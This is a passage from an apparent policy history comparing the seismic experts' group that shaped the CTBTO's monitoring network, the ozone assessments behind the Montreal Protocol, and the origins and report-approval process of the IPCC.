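The experts expected little trouble in detecting tests in the air or the ocean. A deeply buried explosion was harder, because the only sign of it at a distance is seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also produce. The Western scientists trusted only one way of telling the two apart. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test that the United States had carried out in Nevada in September 1957 (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of chemical explosive).

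The delegations discussed three networks.

| Proposal | Stations on land | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Would identify 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 kilotons (a Western estimate) |
| American | About 650 | Would identify 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
| British compromise | 160 to 170, plus about ten ships | Would recognise as natural about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few of those equal to 1 kiloton |

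Both sides accepted the British plan. The size of the network depended largely on how small a secret explosion governments were willing to miss, which was a political question. James Fisk, who led the American delegation, tried to find out whether Washington considered the risk acceptable, but he had no answer by the time the experts agreed. Even with this network, between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would have looked like 5-kiloton explosions. The experts therefore recommended that an international control organ be able to send inspectors to the sites of such events.

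Diplomats from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating over that organ in October 1958. The Western governments wanted it to consist of a conference of all the parties, a small commission, an administrator and the network itself. They planned for 61 people at each station, or about 10,000 for the land stations alone; the UN Secretariat then had a little over 4,000. Their first proposals barred citizens of the host country from a station's 32 technical posts and required an automatic inspection whenever a tremor met certain technical criteria.

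By December the Soviet Union had accepted the outline of this organization but not its powers. It wanted each station to have local staff and one foreign controller, and later raised the number of controllers to four or five. It also wanted each of the three nuclear powers to have a veto over any important decision, including an inspection.

In January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told the Soviet delegation that further explosions in Nevada had shown the experts to be too optimistic. The Americans now thought the network would reliably identify underground explosions only if they were about 20 kilotons or larger, rather than 5. The American physicist Albert Latter also calculated that exploding a bomb in a large cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviet delegation at first refused to reconsider the experts' report, arguing that political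 talks needed a fixed basis. Wadsworth later wrote that the new data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

The new American figures were badly wrong. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s it was apparent that the number was about zero. They estimate that the 1958 network would have performed about ten times better than the United States was asking for in 1963.

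The faulty figures gave opponents of a ban a useful argument, but correct ones would probably not have led to an agency, because the Soviet Union was unlikely to let an international body inspect its territory without its consent. The two sides had already disagreed about foreign staff and the veto before the new data arrived, and the talks continued for another three years. They ended in January 1962, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing and proposed a ban with no international control system. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem of inspection by leaving out underground tests.

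### A permanent group

Experts still met occasionally in Geneva. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, describes a July 1973 meeting that he attended for Italy. Afterwards two young researchers from Sweden's defence research establishment, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would not lead to anything concrete. They wanted a group that worked continuously with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where governments negotiated arms control, set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

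The group had to specify an international system for detecting and locating seismic events and helping to identify them. It had to choose stations, work out how they would send their data, and describe the centres that would process the data, including their cost. It did not have to advise on whether states should ban tests, a question on which its members' governments disagreed.

Governments appointed the members, most of whom came from national seismological or defence institutes. Experts from 27 countries took part in at least one of the first four sessions, though neither the Soviet Union nor Britain sent anyone to the first. By 1984 the number of countries had reached 30, including both superpowers, both German states, and China as an observer. The national institutes did most of the research. The group drew on more than 200 national papers for its third report (Conference on Disarmament,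 1984).

The group also had unusual freedom to run itself. It elected its own chairmen, first Ulf Ericsson of Sweden and then, after his death in 1982, Dahlman, who served until the group finished in 1996. Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary for all twenty years. Members worked by consensus and divided the technical problems among study groups, whose leaders compiled the results between sessions. The disarmament conference renewed the mandate several times without changing these arrangements.

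Because the group stayed in place for so long, it could change its design whenever a test went badly or the technology improved. The experts of 1958, by contrast, had gone home by the time the new Nevada data arrived, and the diplomats had to argue over a report that nobody was responsible for updating.

The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed more than 50 stations around the world. Each would routinely send a few measurements of every tremor, such as when the signal arrived and how strong it was, and would send the full recording, or waveform, only if a country asked for it. The routine messages would travel over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications network. The plan was modest even then, because the telex lines of the 1970s carried about 80 bits a second.

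### Three worldwide tests

The group decided early on that it would have to run a network to find out how well one would perform, because theoretical calculations could not show this. Small trials before 1984 exposed several weaknesses. Most good stations were in the northern hemisphere, hardly any data came through from Africa or South America, and stations used many different instruments. Three large tests followed the trials.

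| Test | Data that stations sent | Where analysts processed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Routine measurements, mainly over the weather services' network | Experimental centres in up to four cities: Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1991 | Routine measurements and full waveforms, over high-speed links | The same four cities |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | Data in real time, at first from seismic stations only | One prototype centre in Arlington |

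The analysts worked mainly on natural earthquakes, which occur every day and produce waves broadly similar to those from explosions. The tests therefore showed whether the system could collect data and locate events. They were weaker evidence of whether it could detect an explosion that a government was trying to hide, for instance in the kind of cavity Latter had described.

The first major change was the exchange of waveforms, the full seismic recordings. If stations send only measurements, an analyst elsewhere has to trust that someone read the recording correctly. The Soviet Union itself proposed this exchange in August 1986. In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe a new atmosphere in the group after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. By the 1991 test, the system was carrying about 3 megabytes of data a day.

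The group also replaced the four data centres with one. The hardest part of a centre's work is deciding which signals come from the same event. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to those of the 1957 Nevada test, and the waves from each may reach dozens of stations at different times. Analysts have to group the arrivals correctly before they can calculate where an event happened.

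New seismic arrays made this easier. An array is a set of seismometers spread over an area. A computer adds their signals together, with small delays to match the wave's passage across the array, so the wave stands out from most of the background noise. Around 1980, scientists at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, tested an array of only six instruments within about two kilometres. It typically placed regional events within 30 kilometres of where the whole Nordic network put them, and a computer could calculate the locations automatically. A permanent version with 25 instruments opened in 1985, and other countries copied it.

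The third test was the closest to a working system, and Ringdal assessed its first year in NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). The group had planned for 58 primary stations and 93 auxiliary ones, which help refine the location of events the primary stations detect. By January 1996 it had 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations, in 45 countries. Recruiting countries had been harder and much slower than the group expected, and often required another government to provide money or technical help. Coverage was uneven, some communication links were inadequate, and key parts of the system needed backup equipment to reach the target of 99% reliability.

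In regions with enough stations, though, the network detected and located events as well as theory had predicted. A single centre with an international staff also handled the data on time. Ringdal helped to design the system and may have favoured it, but his account of its faults is specific enough to be convincing.

The group wanted to locate events to within an area of 1,000 square kilometres, equal to a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres, but it still had considerable work to do before it could do this on every continent. The treaty later set the same area as the largest that inspectors may search. If the network misplaces an explosion by much more than 18 kilometres, the inspectors could search the wrong place.

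### From the experiment to the treaty

Governments began negotiating a comprehensive ban in Geneva in January 1994, a month after the members of the disarmament conference decided to take the group's work into account. In March the seismologists presented their plan for the third test, and the negotiators realised that the future organization could take over the test's data centre and save a lot of money.

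Late in 1994 the negotiators formed a committee to design the whole monitoring system. Its chairman was Peter Marshall, a British scientist who had attended the seismologists' group in the 1980s, and many other members of the group joined him. The committee drew its list of 50 primary seismic stations largely from those taking part in the third test. The negotiators asked the group itself to list stations for the auxiliary network. It proposed 128, and by late 1995 Marshall had agreement on 119.

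Governments then began to bargain over individual stations. China wanted another underwater listening station, north of Norway, and Russia refused. The Norwegian delegation, which included Ringdal, offered a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen that could also pick up sound waves from the sea, and this became the 120th auxiliary station. Russia then complained that the network covered its own test site better than the American one. The five nuclear powers settled this by adding a primary station in Nevada, about 250 kilometres from the test site, and strengthening another near the Chinese border. India turned against the treaty and refused to have its four stations listed. The bargaining changed only a few places on the list, and the primary network still had 50 stations at the end.

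The committee also had to design networks to detect radioactive particles and gases, low-frequency sound in the air, and sound in the ocean. Countries had shared little knowledge of these methods, so during the negotiations the committee's members had to teach one another what each method could do. They settled on 80 stations for radioactive material, 60 for sound in the air and 11 for sound in the ocean. They left out satellites, which were too expensive, and a few other methods that too few countries understood.

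The disarmament conference could act only by consensus, and India and Iran opposed the final text. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The seismologists had held their last session in Geneva the month before.

The group's experiment kept running until February 2000, while a preparatory commission set up the new organization, the CTBTO, in Vienna. The Arlington centre transferred its software to Vienna in stages, finishing in early 2002. According to Console, many former members of the group joined the staff or represented their countries on the commission's verification committee. The CTBTO took over the group's station list, data centre, software and many of its people, which makes this a clear case of a blueprint. It was not a conversion, because the group never acquired any powers and stopped meeting once its work was done.

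### What the organization can do

The full monitoring system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and 303 of the 337 facilities had passed certification by November 2021. Console wrote in 2025 that the data flow was 36 gigabytes a day. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the data centre analysed them for the states that had signed the treaty.

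The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed it when Ringdal and colleagues finished their history in 2021. The organization is formally still a preparatory commission, and the CTBTO Youth Group (2026) described the commission's main tasks as promoting the treaty and getting the verification system ready for when the treaty takes effect.

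For now, the CTBTO can monitor but not inspect. Once the treaty is in force, any member will be able to request an inspection, which will need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 countries on the Executive Council. Inspectors could then search the suspected area and, as a last step, drill for radioactive samples. Ringdal and colleagues expect these votes, cast by governments rather than seismologists, to be the organization's most important decisions.

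The CTBTO's staff also cannot say that a country has broken the treaty. Delegations insisted early in the negotiations that member states should make that judgement. The data centre sends member states its raw data and lists of events, including lists that leave out events that look natural, and each government draws its own conclusions. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, report breaches themselves. In Norway, the research institute NORSAR advises the government on suspicious events in more detail than the CTBTO's staff may give its members. Many developing countries have no such institute and may have to rely on someone else's opinion.

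The group had built this limit into its design long before the negotiations. Its 1984 report described the exchange of data as a way to help states with their own verification. This probably made it easier for governments on both sides of the Cold War to take part, since no member risked helping create a body that could accuse its own country.

### Did the group cause the agency?

An international organization to police a test ban had first been proposed 18 years before the group met, so the group did not create the demand for one. There is also little sign that its findings persuaded governments to want a ban. Richards and Zavales show that by the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. No comprehensive ban followed soon afterwards, which suggests that better detection was not enough to bring one about. Governments carried out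 more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week, in the three decades after the early talks failed.

The end of the Cold War created the opening for a treaty. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and dissolved the following year. Even Ringdal and colleagues, who have every reason to stress the importance of the group's work, describe the negotiations as "exploiting a window of political opportunity". The group had finished its basic design in 1978 and then waited some sixteen years for governments to negotiate a treaty that could use it.

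The negotiators could probably have designed a seismic network without the group, though a cruder one. No standing group had spent twenty years on the other three monitoring networks, yet the negotiators agreed on all three in roughly the same period as the seismic one. This weakens a better argument for the group, that the treaty might have failed without it because the opportunity would have passed before anyone could design a network.

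The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the negotiators could model the other networks on the seismic one, so these also benefited from the group's work. Buried explosions were the hardest part of verification, and American doubts about them had done much damage in 1959. By 1996 a sceptical government could no longer say that nobody knew whether a seismic network would work, because one was already running.

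The agency had also become easier to accept. Instead of a network with 10,000 staff and stations run largely by foreigners, governments now had one whose stations the host countries could run themselves. The group was only partly responsible for this change. Computers and arrays had improved for other reasons, and the Western powers had already accepted local staff in a 1962 draft treaty, after becoming more confident that they could detect explosions from far away.

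The group largely determined the design of the CTBTO's seismic monitoring and allowed the organization to start with a working system, which is enough to make it a forerunner. It probably did not cause the CTBTO's creation, because governments that wanted a ban in the mid-1990s would have needed some body to monitor it anyway. How much time the group saved is harder to judge, partly because the fullest accounts of its influence come from former members.

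VERTIC (2019), a verification organization, used the seismologists' group as the precedent for a proposed group of scientific experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, and planned consultations about the proposal in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America.

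## The ozone assessments and the Montreal Protocol: binding rules without an agency

Governments acted faster on the ozone layer than on the test ban, but they set up fewer institutions. In September 1987, the year after an international team of scientists published a large assessment of the danger, governments agreed to binding limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in the Montreal Protocol. They have never created an agency to enforce those limits.

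Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, threatened this ozone. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

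### Ten years of research without controls

The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway were the first countries to act, banning most CFC sprays in the late 1970s without waiting for an international panel. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) held a meeting in Washington in March 1977, where 32 countries adopted a 21-point research plan, according to *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, a web page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977) noted that the meeting did not discuss how to control emissions.

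That May, UNEP's governing council set up a Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer to oversee the plan. The committee reviewed research and periodically assessed the state of knowledge. According to UNEP, eleven countries, several international organizations and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the industry whose products were under suspicion, attended its third session in Paris in November 1979.

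The council praised the committee's work in 1980 and urged governments to reduce their use of the two main CFCs. The next year it decided to have legal and technical experts draft a treaty, and they began in January 1982. The assessment usually credited for the Protocol came four years later, so it cannot have started the negotiations.

The negotiators soon split into two camps. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC sprays, as most of them already had. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its companies little because they had capacity to spare. Each side's proposal put the burden on the other, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties only to cooperate on research and exchange information. Governments also agreed to resume talks on a protocol that would set limits. Climate negotiators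 later copied this sequence of a general framework followed by a binding protocol.

### From Vienna to Montreal

Two years later, many of the same governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs. Historians still disagree about why, because several things had changed in the meantime.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. This ozone hole alarmed the public, but nobody had predicted it or could yet explain it, so the negotiators largely left it out of their discussions. Two weeks after governments signed the Protocol, a research expedition announced its first evidence that chlorine had caused the hole.

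The assessment came out in 1986. Robert Watson of NASA coordinated about 150 scientists from eleven countries, with WMO, UNEP and several other agencies as sponsors. They found that atmospheric levels of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in ten years. The models predicted an average ozone loss of about 9% by the second half of the 21st century if emissions stayed at their 1980 rate. But new uses had made up for the spray bans, and by 1984 American and world production had passed its earlier peak.

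In September 1986 an alliance of American CFC producers and users dropped its opposition to international limits, as did DuPont, the world's largest producer.

The Protocol required industrialised countries to freeze their CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels, cut them by 20% from 1993 and halve them from 1998. The experts' influence is easiest to see in how the treaty counts the chemicals. Each has an ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the ozone that a tonne of it destroys divided by the ozone that a tonne of CFC-11 destroys. A country's controlled amount is a weighted sum:

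controlled amount = (tonnes of chemical 1 × its ODP) + (tonnes of chemical 2 × its ODP) + …

The treaty assigns CFC-113, a solvent, an ozone-depletion potential (ODP) of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of it count as 80. A country can choose which CFCs to cut first as long as its weighted total falls. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so countries can calculate it without counting the equipment that uses CFCs.

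Atmospheric scientists had developed the ODP, and its use in the treaty is the kind of specific borrowing that indicates a blueprint. The 50% figure came instead from a compromise between American negotiators, who had first asked for cuts of up to 95%, and the European Community, which had wanted little more than a freeze.

### Experts, assessments and DuPont

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas gives most of the credit for the rules to an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who agreed on the cause of the problem and wanted regulation. He argues that they affected the timing and strictness of the rules by persuading individuals and holding positions where decisions were made. Their influence on the US government and DuPont mattered most, because other countries and companies responded to what those two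 did.

Haas's evidence is largely about who held which job. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on his account, includes Molina, Rowland, Watson, Farman and Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators. Benedick's place in the network helps explain how scientific arguments reached the talks. It also makes the theory hard to test, because a network that includes the officials who made the policy will look influential whatever the scientists did. The network already had many of the same members in 1985, when the negotiations on limits failed.

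Edward Parson, who published a history of the ozone treaties in 2003, puts more weight on the assessment itself. Before 1986, American, British and other national bodies had published separate reviews with different conclusions, and a government could quote whichever one suited it. So many scientists and agencies backed the 1986 assessment that no rival could compete with it. After that, opponents could still say that controls were expensive, but they could not easily claim that the science gave no reason to worry. Parson's evidence comes from archives and interviews, and is mainly about how the arguments in the negotiations changed. His account fits the order of events better than Haas's does, because the experts were already there before the assessment appeared.

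It fits less well if industry changed its mind for other reasons. Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that companies' control over technology shaped the ozone rules more than most accounts acknowledge. The problem had a mainly technical solution, so governments depended on the few firms that could make substitutes. He accepts that regulation also pushed firms to innovate. Some European officials suspected at the time that DuPont wanted a treaty because it was ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes.

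DuPont's behaviour only partly supports that suspicion. The company cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. In early March 1988 it was still telling US senators that the evidence did not justify deeper cuts. Later that month, after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company with a substitute ready to sell would probably have moved sooner.

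American firms also had a legal reason to want a treaty. A lawsuit had forced the US Environmental Protection Agency to decide by 1987 whether to restrict CFCs further at home. If new restrictions were coming, the companies wanted their foreign competitors to face them too.

The assessment probably helped persuade governments, and there is better evidence for this than that UNSCEAR's reports persuaded anyone to ban nuclear tests. But those governments were already negotiating, and industry in one country already expected regulation. Many of the people who recount these events also took part in them. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) introduces a collection by people "intimately involved" in protecting the ozone layer, and Stephen Andersen co-chaired the Protocol's technical panel for many years.

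### How the treaty keeps up with the science

Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer. The Protocol succeeded because its parties kept tightening it. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries to 1996.

Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. The three current panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and economics. The treaty created these panels, so they could not have been its forerunners. They report to the parties, who can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The change then binds every party without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each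 country has to ratify.

The second half of Parson's argument is about the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). Its committees recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs, for example to clean circuit boards, and these engineers knew what their firms could do without. The committees often found that users could give up a chemical sooner than governments had assumed, and the parties then set earlier deadlines. An outside regulator would have had trouble getting this information. But an engineer whose employer depends on a chemical may not be keen to find a replacement.

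Two other parts of the Protocol gave countries reasons to join. Parties may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing its supply. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a Multilateral Fund to pay the added cost. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the Fund. UNEP, two other UN bodies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects, which include converting factories and training refrigeration technicians.

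### An exemption for strawberry plants

Methyl bromide is a pesticide that also destroys ozone. Industrialised countries had to stop using it by 2005, except for quarantine treatments and "critical uses" that the parties approve. Canada was the only country with a critical-use exemption for 2025. Its nurseries used methyl bromide to fumigate soil before planting strawberry runners, the young plants they sell to fruit growers.

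Only Canada's government could nominate the growers' use, and TEAP's methyl bromide committee then reviewed the nomination. The committee applies criteria that the parties adopted in 1997. Losing the chemical would have to disrupt the market significantly, and growers must have no feasible alternative. The country must also show that it is limiting emissions and looking for substitutes, and that existing stocks are insufficient. TEAP (2024) published an interim review in May, which gave governments time to discuss it before their autumn meeting.

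TEAP only makes recommendations; the Meeting of the Parties, where every member state is represented, decides. The parties allowed Canada 2.85 tonnes for 2025, minus its existing stock, and told it to report how it used the exemption (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVI/8*). They had allowed it 3.857 tonnes the year before (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXV/15*).

Canada has prohibited the manufacture, import and export of methyl bromide since January 2005, apart from exempt uses (Government of Canada, 2024), so a grower who ignored the decision would be breaking Canadian law. In June 2025 Canada's pesticide regulator went further than the treaty and cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

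Larger requests have been more political. In 2003 the parties could not agree on the first round of exemptions, most of which the United States wanted for its farmers, and had to call an extraordinary meeting the following March. As late as 2015 they allowed American strawberry growers 373.66 tonnes, about 130 times what Canada got for 2025.

TEAP comes closer to regulation here than UNSCEAR ever has, because it judges individual applications. The parties have still trusted it enough to keep using it for two decades of exemptions. Velasco and colleagues argue that panels keep governments' trust by staying out of regulation, but TEAP's record suggests that a panel can get quite close to regulatory decisions if someone else makes them.

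### Who does the work of an agency

An ozone agency might have combined several functions that the Protocol divides among different bodies.

| Function | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Assessing | The three expert panels |
| Setting limits | The Meeting of the Parties |
| Collecting production and trade data | National governments, which report each year to the Ozone Secretariat |
| Monitoring the atmosphere | National research agencies and university networks |
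| Inspecting and punishing firms | National regulators, customs officers and courts |
| Dealing with states that break the rules | A committee of ten states makes recommendations, and the Meeting of the Parties decides |

The Ozone Secretariat is a small office within UNEP in Nairobi. The parties approved a 2026 budget of about $5.9 million for the Protocol's trust fund, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The Secretariat has a modest operational power in its right to receive each country's data, but it cannot visit countries to check the data.

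The Implementation Committee, the ten states that review compliance, mostly works by negotiation. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) gives several examples from the committee's July meeting. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had exceeded its 2024 limit for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of refrigerants, by 82%. It offered to comply by 2035, but the parties refused to accept such a long delay, so it submitted a plan for 2027. Israel reported that it had used 2.7 times its 2024 allowance of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a temporary replacement for CFCs, and explained that its armed forces and hospitals had needed them during the war. By 2025 it was well under the limit again.

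North Korea has been the hardest case. It exceeded its agreed HCFC limits in 2021 and 2023 and the Protocol's own limit in 2024. In November 2025 the parties suspended HCFC trade with it, the first time they had used this penalty. North Korea replied that it could not comply without technical help, which UN Security Council sanctions were blocking. The suspension may change little in practice, since no country had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021.

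The committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A Secretariat official told the July meeting that, as far as he knew, the committee had never done so. The Multilateral Fund has sometimes had more access. When it paid China to close its CFC plants, it made the money conditional on regular audits of production. As with the IAEA's early safeguards, governments accepted outside checks more easily when they came with assistance.

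CFCs were also unusually easy to control without international inspectors. A few large companies made most of them, and the chemicals have no natural source, so unexplained emissions eventually show up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production. The following year another team traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after China took action against illegal producers. Scientists were able to detect the unreported production from research stations, but it took years, and the region had to be within range of the instruments.

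### Compliance and recovery

By July 2026, all 197 parties other than Armenia had reported their data for 2024. That November, the Ozone Secretariat announced that the Protocol had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. This figure covers the uses that the treaty controls and excludes feedstocks, which factories turn into other chemicals. Feedstock production reached 2.16 million tonnes in 2024.

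The Protocol exempts feedstocks because its parties assumed that only about 0.5% would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that continuing industrial emissions are slowing the recovery. These emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

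WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of this year. Single seasons are a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 ozone hole was one of the least severe in over two decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, and estimated that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

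Governments have been less willing to strengthen the institutions than to tighten the limits. TEAP estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.75 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026). At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. They also took up HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because the atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reports can explain. They asked for more research and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on the arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

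## The climate panel IPCC and why no climate regulator followed

In 1985 Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just persuaded governments to sign the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, and he wanted a similar agreement on climate. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992 and have since added the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. They also created the IPCC, the assessment body most often proposed as a model for AI. But no international agency can inspect a power station or force a country to meet its emissions target.

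### From six experts to a panel of governments

In October 1985 scientists from several countries met at Villach in Austria, speaking for themselves rather than their governments. They agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would probably bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history. The next year UNEP, WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental body, each nominated two experts to an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases.

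Agrawala (1997) writes in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* that this group had little influence because it had no money, no defined set of questions and no duty to report to governments. One observer compared its six members to private consultants. A foundation paid for two workshops under the group's name in 1987, and the participants proposed that policymakers limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala, who had worked for the IPCC as an analyst, objects that the science could not support such a general threshold, and that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement.

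Tolba had meanwhile written to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, urging action. American officials disagreed about how to reply. The Department of Energy, which was conducting its own climate assessment, dismissed the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a convention but wanted governments to settle the disputed science first. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures.

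They compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing climate change. The Department of Energy got its official experts, the White House got more time, and the other two agencies got a process that might lead to a treaty. WMO's executive council adopted the idea in mid-1987, a year before the hot American summer that people sometimes credit with prompting the panel. The IPCC first met in November 1988, and the advisory group held its last meeting in 1990.

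There was also a better reason for involving governments. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the panel's first chairman, told a sceptical colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. Skodvin quotes this remark in *Origin and Design* but thinks the United States probably also wanted more control over any discussion of climate policy. Her account relies heavily on Agrawala's research, so the two accounts are not independent evidence of American motives.

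The new design gave governments considerable control. The IPCC's members are states, which meet in a plenary to elect its officers and decide which reports it will write. The United States also chaired the working group on responses to climate change, and appointed a State Department official to the post. According to Skodvin, it reportedly used the position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent. As with UNSCEAR, the United States supported a study partly to delay a decision, though this study also made a treaty more likely.

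### How governments and scientists write a report

The IPCC (2013) has detailed rules for each stage.

| Stage | What the experts do | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Draft an outline at a special meeting | Nominate participants, then decide whether to have the report and settle its outline, schedule and budget |
| Choosing authors | Elected officers of each working group select the authors | Nominate candidates, as observer organizations also may |
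| First review | Outside experts comment on the draft, normally for eight weeks | Receive a copy for information |
| Second review | Experts comment on a revised draft | Comment too, for at least eight weeks |
| Approval | Authors defend the summary for policymakers | Agree every line of the summary |
| Acceptance | Complete the full report | Accept it as balanced and comprehensive, without debating each line |

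The summary must be relevant to policy and may set out evidence and options, but it may not recommend a policy. The rules also require two to four review editors for most chapters. Once the panel has accepted a report, it publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

The sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers, according to Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*. The full report is around 8,000 pages long, and the summary of its final volume is 34.

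Governments can influence a report well before they see a draft. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* notes that some have opposed the words "fossil fuel" in outlines. De Pryck observed the panel's plenaries between 2014 and 2022 and describes in detail how line-by-line approval works, with governments and authors agreeing on every sentence of the summary.

An approval session usually lasts a week. The authors sit on a podium while delegates propose changes to each sentence or figure. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If a few countries remain unhappy, they step aside with the authors to look for a compromise. If many countries are unhappy, the chair sets up a separate group with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. If this fails, the panel can record the disagreement or governments can agree to delete the passage.

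The authors have some power, because the panel would face severe criticism if governments changed a finding without the authors' consent. In 2014 government delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice, but they became more cooperative after the authors threatened to resign.

### A dispute about the Kyoto Protocol

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of an IPCC volume on cutting emissions. The volume's chapter on international cooperation concluded that the Kyoto Protocol had had limited effects on global emissions because some countries had not ratified it, some had missed their targets, and the targets covered only part of the world economy.

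Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several did not want this judgement in an approved text. The final summary mentions only that the Protocol "offers lessons" on matters such as participation and environmental effectiveness. Robert Stavins, an economist who co-led the chapter, complained afterwards that delegates had removed almost three quarters of the summary's draft text on international cooperation. Delegates also rejected a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income.

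The full chapter kept its conclusion, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary. The dispute also suggests a limit on how much a panel like this can help bring about an agency. It will struggle to persuade governments that a treaty needs stronger powers if they can delete from the summary the finding that the treaty has not worked well.

In return for these concessions, the panel gets agreement on the science. Buck and colleagues report that governments in the UN climate talks, which also work by consensus, do not usually question an approved summary. Delegates can then argue about what to do without reopening the question of whether humans are warming the planet.

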